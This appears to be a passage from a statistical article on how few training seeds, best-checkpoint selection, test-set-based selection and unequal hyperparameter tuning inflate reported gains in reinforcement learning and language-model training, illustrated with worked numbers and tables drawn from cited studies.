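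Having few runs also inflates the improvements that pass the significance test. Suppose two methods have five runs each, and the true gap between them, d, equals the standard deviation between runs, s. The gap between their observed averages has a standard deviation of 0.63s, so it is significant only if it exceeds 1.24s. That happens about 35 per cent of the time, and the observed gap is then at least 24 per cent too large, and about two thirds too large on average. If papers appear mainly when the result is significant, selection inflates the improvements they report, just as it inflates best-checkpoint scores.

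These formulas assume roughly normal scores, but a *permutation test* does not. It measures how unusual the observed gap is among all the ways of dividing the same scores into two groups. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to choose which three scores belong to the new method. The most extreme outcome is that all three beat all three baseline runs. The reverse is equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

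| Runs per method | Ways to assign the scores | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per method, a permutation test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the gap. A t-test can, but only because it assumes the scores follow a particular distribution, and three scores are far too few to check that. Even with ten runs, a permutation test could not give a p-value as low as the 0.0016 from Henderson and colleagues.

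### When the first three runs happen to agree

Using *CRAX*, a fast simulator for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) were able to run far more seeds than usual. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, and measured how the 95 per cent confidence interval around the final score narrowed as they added seeds. Averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and safety cost, the interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three, and 22 per cent with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30 per cent with 20 seeds, because some agents never learned a useful policy.

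On two of the tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and an agent pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A reader of a three-seed paper could not have known that results varied more than the error bars showed.

Tomilin and colleagues observe that the interval shrinks only slowly after five seeds, and they use ten for most of their results. That is a sensible use of computing resources, but five seeds are still not enough, because an interval of 22 per cent either way will not separate two methods that differ by 10 per cent.

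A handful of runs is especially likely to agree by luck when runs either succeed or fail outright. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About two thirds of the score distributions failed a test of normality. Some were heavily skewed, and others had two separate peaks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed. The mean plus or minus one standard deviation, often reported in papers to show spread, did not reach the cluster of failed runs.

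If a method fails in 30 per cent of training runs, three runs will all succeed 34 per cent of the time, and five runs will all succeed 17 per cent of the time. A team whose runs all succeeded would report a high score with tight error bars and honestly believe that the method is reliable.

Tanaka and Mahmood also object to using a confidence interval for the mean as a measure of spread. The interval's width shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs, but someone who trains the method once still faces the same 30 per cent chance of failure. They propose reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs instead. Estimating those percentiles also takes many runs, so three seeds are still too few.

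### How noisy is language model training?

Language models start from a capable pretrained network, so their final scores might vary less between runs than those of an agent trained from scratch. Measurements partly support this, with one large exception.

The exception is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The paper reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on the same Greek data, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low run, accuracy on logic questions fell to 35.6 per cent, against 54 to 56 per cent in the others, and the model left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time. This looks more like an occasional failure than steady variation between runs. The repeated runs invalidated five conclusions that the team had already written down. The paper's estimate that training noise is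 twice sampling noise is rough, since it seems to compare the 7.7-point range of the three scores with the ±3.4-point sampling margin.

Several papers have repeated reinforcement learning runs on language models, nearly always with three seeds. Many of them use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) each compare GRPO with a modified version. *PRIOR* (2026) applies the same GRPO training to two starting models that answer questions about images. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) repeats its own method three times but not the GRPO baseline. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained models to write programs under three rewards that differed in how strictly they tested for speed.

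| Source | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points | Difference in accuracy between the methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 4.4 | 6.3 at most |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | about 0.7 to 1.0 | small |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 0.5 or less | 0.1 between the strictest and loosest reward |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.2 |
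| *QLPO* | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| *PRIOR* | 0.19 and 1.08 | 2.1 |
| *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* | 0.03 | 3.9, against a single baseline run |

Most of the reinforcement learning standard deviations are around half a point to one point. If s is 0.5, a few runs per method are enough to detect a true 2-point gain, so the estimate of 99 runs from *What Broke & Why* does not apply everywhere. Still, three runs give a very poor estimate of s. For normally distributed scores, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. That interval is 2.3 to 27.7 for the Greek model's 4.4, and 0.3 to 3.1 for an observed 0.5.

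Judging by the two values from *PRIOR*, one starting model appears to give results more than five times as variable as the other. A difference that large would matter a great deal for best-checkpoint reporting, which favours the noisier method. But with three runs each, a ratio this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time even if both had the same noise.

The spread also depends on what researchers measure. Zheng and colleagues focused more on how their models fail than on how often they succeed. On hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter models exceeded the time or memory limit 17.3 per cent of the time under the loosest of the three rewards and 8.7 per cent under the strictest, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the difference is far larger than the noise. Wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5 to 49.0 per cent, and the latter figure had a standard deviation of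 3.3 points, several times the spread in overall accuracy. *QLPO* acknowledges that its gain in accuracy is within the noise, but answers became 27 per cent shorter on one model and 49 per cent shorter on the other, and this held across seeds.

Averages over several benchmarks are steadier than scores on one small test. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. The main experiment used seed 42, and later runs added two more seeds.

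| Training seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO / GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 8.6 / 7.6 | 52.2 / 47.8 |
| 7 | 8.3 / 8.4 | 46.7 / 43.3 |
| 123 | 8.2 / 8.7 | 46.7 / 44.4 |

Averaged over three seeds, the new method leads by 0.1 points on pass@1. It leads by a full point with seed 42 and loses with the other two. The gain in pass@256 is more believable because it appears with every seed, though it is also largest with seed 42. There is no need to suspect that seed 42 was chosen for this reason, since one of the three had to give the largest gain and 42 is a popular default.

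Winning on every seed is useful evidence, but three seeds are few. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three paired comparisons a quarter of the time. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method won on all three seeds at both model sizes, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. Six wins out of six would happen by chance only 3 per cent of the time, and the gains are about four times the run-to-run standard deviation, so this result looks solid.

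Using the same seed for two runs does not guarantee similar scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was quite small. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and training amplifies the tiny rounding differences that result.

Researchers stop at three runs mainly because each run takes so much computing time. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs by Zheng and colleagues took about 44 hours on 256 graphics processors, or about 11,000 processor-hours. Sixteen runs for each of two methods would take about 360,000 processor-hours. Even *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a large project on how performance grows with computing power, estimated its margin of error from three runs. It put the uncertainty in the performance a method would eventually reach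 at ±0.02, or 2 percentage points.

### Error bars that leave out the training run

A paper can report error bars that don't measure training noise at all. Error bars computed over evaluation seeds or by resampling test questions come from a single training run, so they can't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

The Greek fine-tuning runs that scored 68.7 and 76.2 used the same recipe. Applying the ±3.4-point margin to each score separately gives intervals of 65.3 to 72.1 and 72.8 to 79.6. Because these intervals don't overlap, a reader would wrongly conclude that the second run used a better recipe.

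*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) uses one training run per configuration and states explicitly that its confidence intervals apply to fixed outputs and "do not describe variation across training runs". Many papers leave readers to work out this limitation from a caption.

Error bars can also cover only part of training. Language models are trained in several stages, and repeating the last one takes much less compute than repeating them all. In one experiment, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) starts every run of the final reinforcement learning stage from the same partly trained model, and it warns that the resulting spread does not measure the variation of the full pipeline. The alignment midtraining study described earlier has the same limit, because it repeated only its last fine-tuning stage.

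A third gap appears when researchers repeat only some of their experiments. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) has three seeds for its headline setting, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and one seed for every other combination of model and subject. The repeated runs show that the headline result did not depend on one lucky seed. Applying the 0.4 to the other settings assumes that they are equally stable. Repeating only the new method, as *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* does, leaves a similar gap, because an unlucky baseline run would inflate the measured improvement just as much as a lucky run of the new method.

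### Keeping only the best runs

Some researchers train many runs and average only the best few. Henderson and colleagues found this practice in the papers that introduced A3C and ACKTR, two influential algorithms. It is best-checkpoint selection applied to whole runs. Testing the selected runs again does not remove the bias, because they do perform better than a typical run.

For normally distributed scores, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the method's true mean, and the best three average 1.07 above it. With the invented team's standard deviation of 2.7 points, keeping the best five adds 2.0 points. The five kept runs also vary less than the full set. Their standard deviation is about 60 per cent of the true value, so the error bars on the inflated average are about 40 per cent too short. If the method sometimes fails outright, dropping the "unsuccessful"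 runs can hide the failures completely.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open language model, with randomly assigned rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. The training was repeated with 32 seeds. When the training inputs looked like ordinary tasks, the model's score changed by more than ten points in 16 of the 32 runs, falling in 12 and rising in four. The experiment gives no evidence that random rewards tend to help, but a team that trained five such models and published only the best would have had about an even chance of reporting a gain of more than ten points.

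Agarwal and colleagues argue that training N times and keeping the best result is a different algorithm from training once, and requires N times as much training. This is their answer to the common defence that a real user could do the same. The best of N runs is a single result from that larger algorithm, so measuring the algorithm's performance would mean repeating the whole procedure several times and giving the baseline the same N attempts.

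## How much does reporting the best checkpoint change a result?

Keeping the best checkpoint of a single run is also a different algorithm from keeping the last one. Three studies from 2026 measured how much the choice changes the score, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### The rules in use

Researchers pick the checkpoint they report in at least eight ways, and the resulting scores estimate different things.

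| Rule | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | What one run of the chosen length yields, with no selection |
| Fixed budget | The same, with every method stopped after equal steps, data or computing time |
| Best training reward | Performance on the training tasks, with an upward bias |
| Best on a selection set, then scored on a test set | What a user gets by training, selecting on separate data and deploying the winner |
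| Best on the test set | The winner's true performance plus the selection bias |
| Best separately for each benchmark | A mixture of several checkpoints, plus a larger bias |
| Peak of the averaged learning curve | Performance at one stopping step for all runs, plus a small bias |
| Average of each run's own peak | Performance with a separate stopping step for each run, plus a larger bias |

The first two rules agree only if all methods train for the same number of steps. In one set of maths experiments in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, the four runs lasted between 340 and 460 steps, so comparing their final checkpoints would have meant comparing models with different amounts of training.

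Choosing a checkpoint by training reward takes almost no extra work because the software already logs those rewards. However, in the libraries that Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed, the logged figure averages recent episodes played by several successive policies, so a high value can't be attributed to any one policy. Some experiments on preference training instead stop at the peak of the gold reward, but real users usually cannot observe that reward.

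The last two rules gave the invented RLVR team 49.8 and 52.0 at the middle learning rate. The peak of the averaged curve can't exceed the average of the runs' individual peaks, because no run scores above its own peak. The two are equal only if all runs peak at the same step.

Averaging the runs before picking a checkpoint also reduces the noise. If the team's 20 checkpoints are all equally good, picking each run's peak adds at most 4.2 points, as before. Picking the peak of a five-run average adds at most 1.9, because averaging five independent scores divides the noise by √5. A user can also copy a stopping step that is the same for every run, provided that the team found it on other runs or other test questions.

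### Early warnings from Atari

Researchers training agents on Atari games faced this choice years before those training language models. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) recommended reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, which gives a method no credit for a peak it later lost. Echevarrieta and colleagues cite the paper when describing two habits that are still common: returning the last policy by default and reporting the best of several periodic evaluations.

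A year later, Clary and colleagues showed that a single high score is weak evidence that an agent is good. Their Breakout agents averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of 3.2. If that error was calculated over all 1,000 games, individual games had a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the highest score among a few games mostly identifies a lucky game. They found that most researchers who select one agent from several choose the one with the highest mean, but a few choose the one with the highest maximum. The maximum did not reliably identify a good agent in any of the four sets they plotted.

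They advised playing many games with each trained agent and publishing the whole distribution of scores, which takes far less computing than training more agents. This addresses noise in testing a finished policy but leaves open which checkpoint of a run should count as that policy.

### Fine-tuning runs where the gain disappeared

The cleanest measurement of the bias comes from *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of worked answers. Its learning curves may well be smoother than those of reinforcement learning. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, collected 75 completed runs of open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly trained on small sets of maths problems. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points above the worst. On average,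 the best checkpoint beat the final one by 0.97 points on the full test.

To see how much of this was real, they split the test questions at random into two halves. They chose the checkpoint that did best on one half, then compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 random splits of each test, using each half in turn to choose the checkpoint.

| How they chose the checkpoint | Gain over the final checkpoint, on the half used to choose | Gain on the other half |
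|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +1.33 (0.92 to 1.80) | +0.05 (−0.22 to 0.34) |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.28 (0.08 to 0.51) | −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.17) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. Nearly all the gain from choosing by accuracy disappeared on questions not used to make the choice.

The 0.97-point gain on the full test fits the same explanation. Scores on half a test have √2 times the noise of scores on the whole test, so if that gain were pure noise, selecting on half the questions should raise it to about 1.37 points. Chang and colleagues measured 1.33.

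The 3.5-point spread between the best and worst checkpoints also doesn't prove that they differed in quality. Suppose ten equally good checkpoints take a 500-question test and score about 50 per cent. If their errors are independent, noise alone will separate the best from the worst by about 6.9 points on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, because the checkpoints tend to miss the same questions, the average gap is still 3.4 points.

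The rule in the second row of the table doesn't use the answer key. It picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. Even so, the gain was 0.31 points larger on the questions used for selection. A team can therefore inflate its score by selecting a checkpoint on the test questions, even without looking at the correct answers.

Selecting on separate validation data removes this bias, but in these experiments it didn't find better checkpoints than the final one. Over 81 runs, choosing by accuracy on roughly 300 validation examples gave test scores 0.01 points below those of the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.24. Choosing by validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers, gave scores 0.76 points below those of the final checkpoint. A paper that compared only these two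 rules could report a gain of 0.74 points from selecting by accuracy, even though neither rule improved on the final checkpoint.

Increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 raised the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoints by 0.32 points. After fixing their analysis plan, Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions. Increasing the validation set from 32 questions to 1,024 raised accuracy by 0.87 points, but the chosen checkpoints still beat the final ones by only 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

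Selection may still help slightly, since all of these intervals are compatible with a true gain of 0.2 points. Results also varied around the averages, with the selected checkpoint doing better in 9 of 19 maths configurations and worse in the other 10.

### Twenty-four RLVR runs under three rules

For reinforcement learning on language models, the most direct evidence comes from an appendix to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*. Its method branches a half-finished solution into several continuations, so that training can reward individual steps of the solution. The paper compares four rules for choosing where to branch, two of them new, on three models in both maths and programming. This gives 24 training runs, each tested every 20 training steps.

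The main results use the checkpoint with the highest average score across the benchmarks. The appendix rescores every run in two other ways. One uses the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and the other uses a fixed budget, stopping all runs in a group at the same step. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark adds 1.98 points over the fixed budget for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. It adds 0.52 points over choosing one checkpoint by its average, so choosing by average adds about 1.3 points over the fixed budget.

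The paper's main maths claims hold under every checkpoint-selection rule, with one of the new methods leading on every model. Under the reported rule, the leads over the strongest baseline are 2.6, 4.2 and 0.9 points. Several smaller differences disappear or reverse at a fixed budget. On the OLMo model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 in maths at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at a fixed budget. In programming on the Qwen model, one of the new methods led by 0.4 points at its best checkpoint, but a baseline led at the fixed budget.

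The three-way comparison is more than most papers offer, but it can't show how much of the 1.3-point difference is real improvement. The team chose checkpoints using the same benchmarks it reported, so the headline scores are "best on the test set" scores. At the scores the OLMo model reached, evaluation noise in the benchmark average is at most about 1 point. With that much noise, picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints could add about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.3 points the team found.

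Testing the best checkpoints again would help to answer this, but it's no longer possible for some runs. The maths runs on two of the three models saved no checkpoints, and their reported "best checkpoint" scores come from the validation logs.

### When the final policy is the worse choice

Echevarrieta and colleagues were concerned with the opposite problem: if a policy peaks and then declines, reporting the last checkpoint understates what training achieved, and a user who deploys that checkpoint gets a worse policy than necessary. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds for each task, and evaluated each policy over 500 episodes from the same set of starting positions. This gave them a nearly noise-free learning curve, which most studies lack, against which to judge each selection rule.

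They measured how far a run had declined from its peak by its *degradation*:

(best return so far − last return) / (best return so far − average return so far).

If the last policy is worse than the average, they set the degradation to 1. They measured how well a rule had chosen by its *selection accuracy*:

(return of the chosen policy − worst return so far) / (best return so far − worst return so far).

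Suppose a run's worst policy scores 0, its average policy 60, its best 100 and its last 80. The degradation is 20/40, or 0.5, because the last policy has lost half of the best policy's lead over the average. The selection accuracy of keeping the last policy is 0.8, which sounds much better even though both measures describe the same 20-point loss.

Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar landing task to 0.44 on a two-legged walking robot. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided every run into an early, a middle and a late phase, giving 21 combinations of task and phase. The median accuracy of keeping the last policy was at least 0.75 in 20 of them and below 0.25 in the other, the early phase on a four-legged robot. So the typical loss from keeping the last policy was moderate, and it was severe mainly when training stopped very early.

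In direct comparisons, selecting on separate validation episodes found a better policy than the last one in 66 per cent of cases with low degradation, 95 per cent with medium degradation and every case with high degradation. It needed only five episodes per evaluation. Choosing by training reward did about as well as keeping the last policy, partly because the reward estimates came from the same episodes that the algorithm had used to update the policy.

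The comparison is slightly biased towards validation. The team chose the number of validation episodes, and how much computing to spend on them, from a grid according to accuracy on these same tasks, while keeping the last policy requires no tuning. This bias could matter when degradation is low and the margin is small, but it can't plausibly explain a success rate of 95 or 100 per cent.

### Reconciling the results

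Selection helps when the policy's true performance varies by more than the noise in its scores. The following table shows the effect of picking the best of ten checkpoints when evaluation noise is 2 points. The figures come from the formula for the real share of a winner's lead, assuming that true performance and noise are both normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of true performance | Winner's apparent lead over the average checkpoint | Real part | Luck |
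|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

In the first two rows, the apparent lead hardly changes although the real part more than triples.

The fine-tuning runs resemble the top row, and the worse control tasks resemble the bottom one. The lunar lander is a control task that resembles the top row, since its policies hardly declined and keeping the last one was already accurate. The studies don't contradict each other. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from selection was mostly luck because their checkpoints barely differed in quality, while Echevarrieta and colleagues had policies that differed a lot, so selection found better ones.

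RLVR runs could fall anywhere between these extremes. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models of up to about a billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, with three seeds per combination. They saved ten checkpoints per run and compared several selection rules on four benchmarks. Across all models, training sets and benchmarks, the results in their tables average 18.7 per cent for the final checkpoint, 18.5 for the checkpoint with the best validation reward and 18.4 for the one with the best training reward, so selecting on a validation set didn't help on these small models.

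The paper's own rule averages 19.9. It picks the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the training questions about which the model was recently least certain. This is appealing because it uses only data that training already logs, and because progress on hard questions may be more informative than progress on easy ones.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than the average gain suggests. The rule has a setting that determines what share of the questions counts as uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues chose this setting for its accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks they report, so they partly tuned their method on test data. The gain over the final checkpoint is 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 on AMC 2023, a test with about 50 problems. On the other two benchmarks, which are larger than AMC 2023 and were not used for tuning, the gain averages 0.2 points.

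### Why a separate peak for each benchmark describes no model

Some papers report the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark. If a model's algebra score peaks at step 200 and its programming score peaks at step 400, such a paper would print both peaks in one row. No single checkpoint achieved both scores, so a user who downloads either one will get a lower score than the paper reports on one of the benchmarks.

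Selecting a separate checkpoint for each benchmark inflates the average score more than selecting one checkpoint by its average. Suppose three benchmarks have independent noise with the same standard deviation, s. The noise in their average has standard deviation s/√3, so separate selection inflates the average √3 times as much. With ten equally good checkpoints and a standard deviation of 2 points per benchmark, the bias in the average is 3.1 points with separate selection and 1.8 points with a single checkpoint.

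The effect becomes extreme when the best checkpoint is chosen separately for each question. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained three small Qwen models, each with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They counted how many questions at least one checkpoint answered correctly, and how many of those the final checkpoint got wrong. They call the second figure the *temporal forgetting score*.

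| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO | Final checkpoint correct | Any checkpoint correct | Temporal forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7 | 58.7 | 19.0 |
| MATH-500 | 73.8 | 89.6 | 15.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

For each of the six trained models, the score averaged above 20 per cent over these three benchmarks. The paper's abstract describes this as the share of final errors that an earlier checkpoint had solved. The score is a share of all questions, so the share of errors is higher. On OlympiadBench, the final checkpoint got 60.3 per cent of the questions wrong. An earlier checkpoint had solved almost a third of these, or 19.0 per cent of all questions.

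No checkpoint scored 58.7 per cent on OlympiadBench, so the table does not show that the model can solve that share of the questions. Reaching that score would require knowing which checkpoint to trust on each question. Selecting a checkpoint separately for each benchmark has the same flaw in a milder form.

"Forgetting" is also too strong a word for much of this. If a model has a constant 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly at each of eight checkpoints, the chance that it is right at least once in the first seven and wrong at the last is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁷), or 63 per cent, even though it has forgotten nothing. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding to reduce this noise, but small changes in the weights can still flip an answer when competing answers have similar probabilities.

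Guessing makes GPQA-Diamond scores harder to interpret because each question has four options. Eight independent random guesses would include the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, so a score of 74.7 is not evidence of lost knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore added TheoremQA, which has no answer options, and still found scores of 20 to 22 per cent.

Using several checkpoints can legitimately improve a result if they are combined without the answer key. Li and colleagues drew answers from all eight checkpoints in turn and took the most common one. With 64 answers per problem on AIME 2024, this got about 21 per cent of problems right, compared with 13 per cent when all 64 answers came from the final checkpoint. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is two or three problems. But the score does describe a system that someone could run, if they are willing to store and load eight models.

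### Selection as part of the algorithm

A team may also build checkpoint selection into its training method. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, did this with TD7, an algorithm for simulated robot control. Algorithms of this type usually update the policy after every step of an episode, so the return of an episode doesn't measure any single policy. TD7 instead works as follows:

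1. It freezes the current policy and plays several *assessment episodes*.
2. It compares the policy's worst episode with that of the saved checkpoint. If an episode falls below the checkpoint's result, the assessment stops early.
3. If the current policy did better, it becomes the new checkpoint.
4. The algorithm then makes all the updates it had postponed, using the assessment episodes as training data along with older ones.

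TD7 returns the saved checkpoint at the end. Fujimoto and colleagues judge each policy by its worst episode because they can run only a few episodes per policy, and a mean over so few might hide an unstable policy's failures. They also keep assessments short early in training, since freezing the policy during an assessment makes the collected data less varied and delays learning. Later in training, using more than 20 episodes per assessment did not harm final performance.

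For TD7, the selected checkpoint is the right one to report, because a user who runs the algorithm gets the same selection without any extra information. The assessment episodes also count towards the 300,000, 1 million or 5 million steps at which Fujimoto and colleagues compare TD7 with other algorithms. The score used to select the checkpoint can still be too high, but only the algorithm uses that score, and the checkpoint is tested separately.

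Comparing TD7 with algorithms that don't use checkpoints mixes the effect of the checkpoints with the effects of TD7's other changes. TD7 beat its predecessor TD3 by 50.7 per cent on average after 5 million steps, but it also represents states and actions in a new way and samples past experience differently. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore tested versions of TD7 with individual components removed. Without such a test, a reader might credit the new representation with an improvement that came from the checkpoints.

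When validation data aren't also used for training, collecting them takes time that could have gone to training. Echevarrieta and colleagues kept validation to about 20 per cent of the learning time. To measure how accurately validation selected policies, they compared the chosen policy with the best one that training would have found if it had also used the validation time. Validation still did better.

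RLVR papers rarely count the answers sampled for validation, although the overhead can be similar. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, each maths validation requires 1,654 sampled answers, and the 20 training steps between validations generate about 7,700. Validation therefore adds roughly a fifth to the number of generated answers. The overhead is the same for all four methods, so the comparison between them remains fair.

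### What RLVR papers say they do

The belief-shift paper notes that selection rules differ across RLVR research and that most papers don't state theirs. *AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which does state its rule, trains a model that can ask other models for help during training and compares it with several other methods. Every reinforcement learning method is tested on a held-out validation set every 10 steps of a 200-step run, and the best of the 20 checkpoints is kept.

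| Paper | Checkpoint reported | Data used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* | Final, at a fixed number of steps | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Best of 20 | A held-out validation set |
| *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* | Best average, with two other rules in an appendix | The benchmarks it reports |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One for each of five selection rules | Training logs or a validation set, with one setting tuned on a reported benchmark |

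The first two papers avoid selecting on the test set, but the first paper's scores estimate what a user gets from training alone, while the second's estimate what a user gets from training plus 20 rounds of validation. Copying a score from one paper into the other's results table would therefore compare two different procedures.

A held-out validation set doesn't remove variation between training runs. The new method in *AIPO* scored 26.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 23.3 for GRPO, but its standard deviation of 0.2 measures only the variation between repeated evaluations, not between training runs.

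Many papers say they report "the best checkpoint" but not whether they chose it on separate data, on the test set or separately for each benchmark. In the 24 belief-shift runs, using each benchmark's peak instead of a fixed budget raised the result by almost 2 points, more than the 0.9-point lead that the paper reports for its new method on the Qwen maths benchmarks.

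## Do new methods still win when every method is tuned equally?

Two methods that follow the same checkpoint rule can still differ in how carefully their hyperparameters were chosen. The team behind a new method has usually tried many settings over several months. It may then run the baseline once with the default settings of a public code library, or copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes comparing a tuned new method with a default baseline as common practice in preference training.

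### How a search creates a lead

Suppose a team unknowingly compares a method with an exact copy of itself. The method's true score has a standard deviation of 3 points across the settings in the search range, and the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The team tries 20 settings for the "new" copy and reports the best score, but runs the baseline at one arbitrary setting. The "new" copy will win by 6.7 points on average.

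About 2.1 points of that lead are luck. The other 4.7 points are a real improvement that would persist across retests, but they come from the search, and the baseline would have gained as much from a search of its own. If the team tries five settings for the baseline, the new copy still leads by about 2.5 points.

A single badly chosen hyperparameter can make a baseline much weaker. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) trained a web-browsing agent with GRPO at several learning rates. The agent's success rate didn't change at the lowest learning rates, fell 15 points at a middle one, and fell to zero at the highest. Researchers who used the middle learning rate for their GRPO baseline could report a 15-point gain for a new method that left the agent's success rate unchanged.

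Training time can be unequal too. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) trained GRPO and one variant for 150 steps, but trained its main method for 180 to see whether it stayed stable. It reports both the final score and the peak over all checkpoints, and the main method had a fifth more training for both. By contrast, *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies, tried three learning rates for its GRPO baseline and used the best one for both methods, which should favor the baseline if it favors either.

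### The best score to expect from a given budget

A tuned score is hard to interpret without knowing how many settings were tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed plotting the expected best score against n, the number of randomly chosen settings tried. At n = 1 the curve equals the average score over all settings, and it rises as n grows.

Estimating the curve takes no extra training. Suppose a team has tried B random settings and sorted their scores from worst to best, v₁ to v_B. The expected best of n is

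Σ vⱼ × [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ],

where the bracket is the chance that vⱼ is the highest of n scores drawn from the list with replacement.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average for n above 1, because drawing with replacement can pick the same setting twice and miss the best one. They instead average the highest score over every group of n different settings, which replaces the bracket with C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n). Their estimate is unbiased, and when every score is 0 or 1 it reduces to the pass@k formula.

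Take two invented methods with five random settings each. Method A scores 46, 47, 48, 49 and 50, and method B scores 20, 36, 44, 48 and 55. The unbiased formula gives these expected best scores:

| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |

Method A is the better choice for someone who can do only one or two training runs, and method B is better for someone who can do three or more. A paper that tried five settings of B and one of A would report a lead of about 7 points for B, and a paper that did the reverse would report a lead of about 9 points for A.

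Dodge and colleagues found that the better method can change with the tuning budget. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 settings, and the neural network did better beyond that. They also compared three ways of representing words, and each was best at some budget, from under two hours of computing to ten days. When they checked 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from 2018, none reported everything Dodge and colleagues recommend, such as the search range and the number of trials.

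The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. In the example, the original formula gives method B an expected best of 52.3 for five settings, whereas the unbiased formula gives 55.0. Tang and colleagues simulated a case with 25 settings in which the original formula gave the wrong winner for budgets of 20 or more. They also found that 95 per cent bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time at n = 20, even with 50 settings to draw from.

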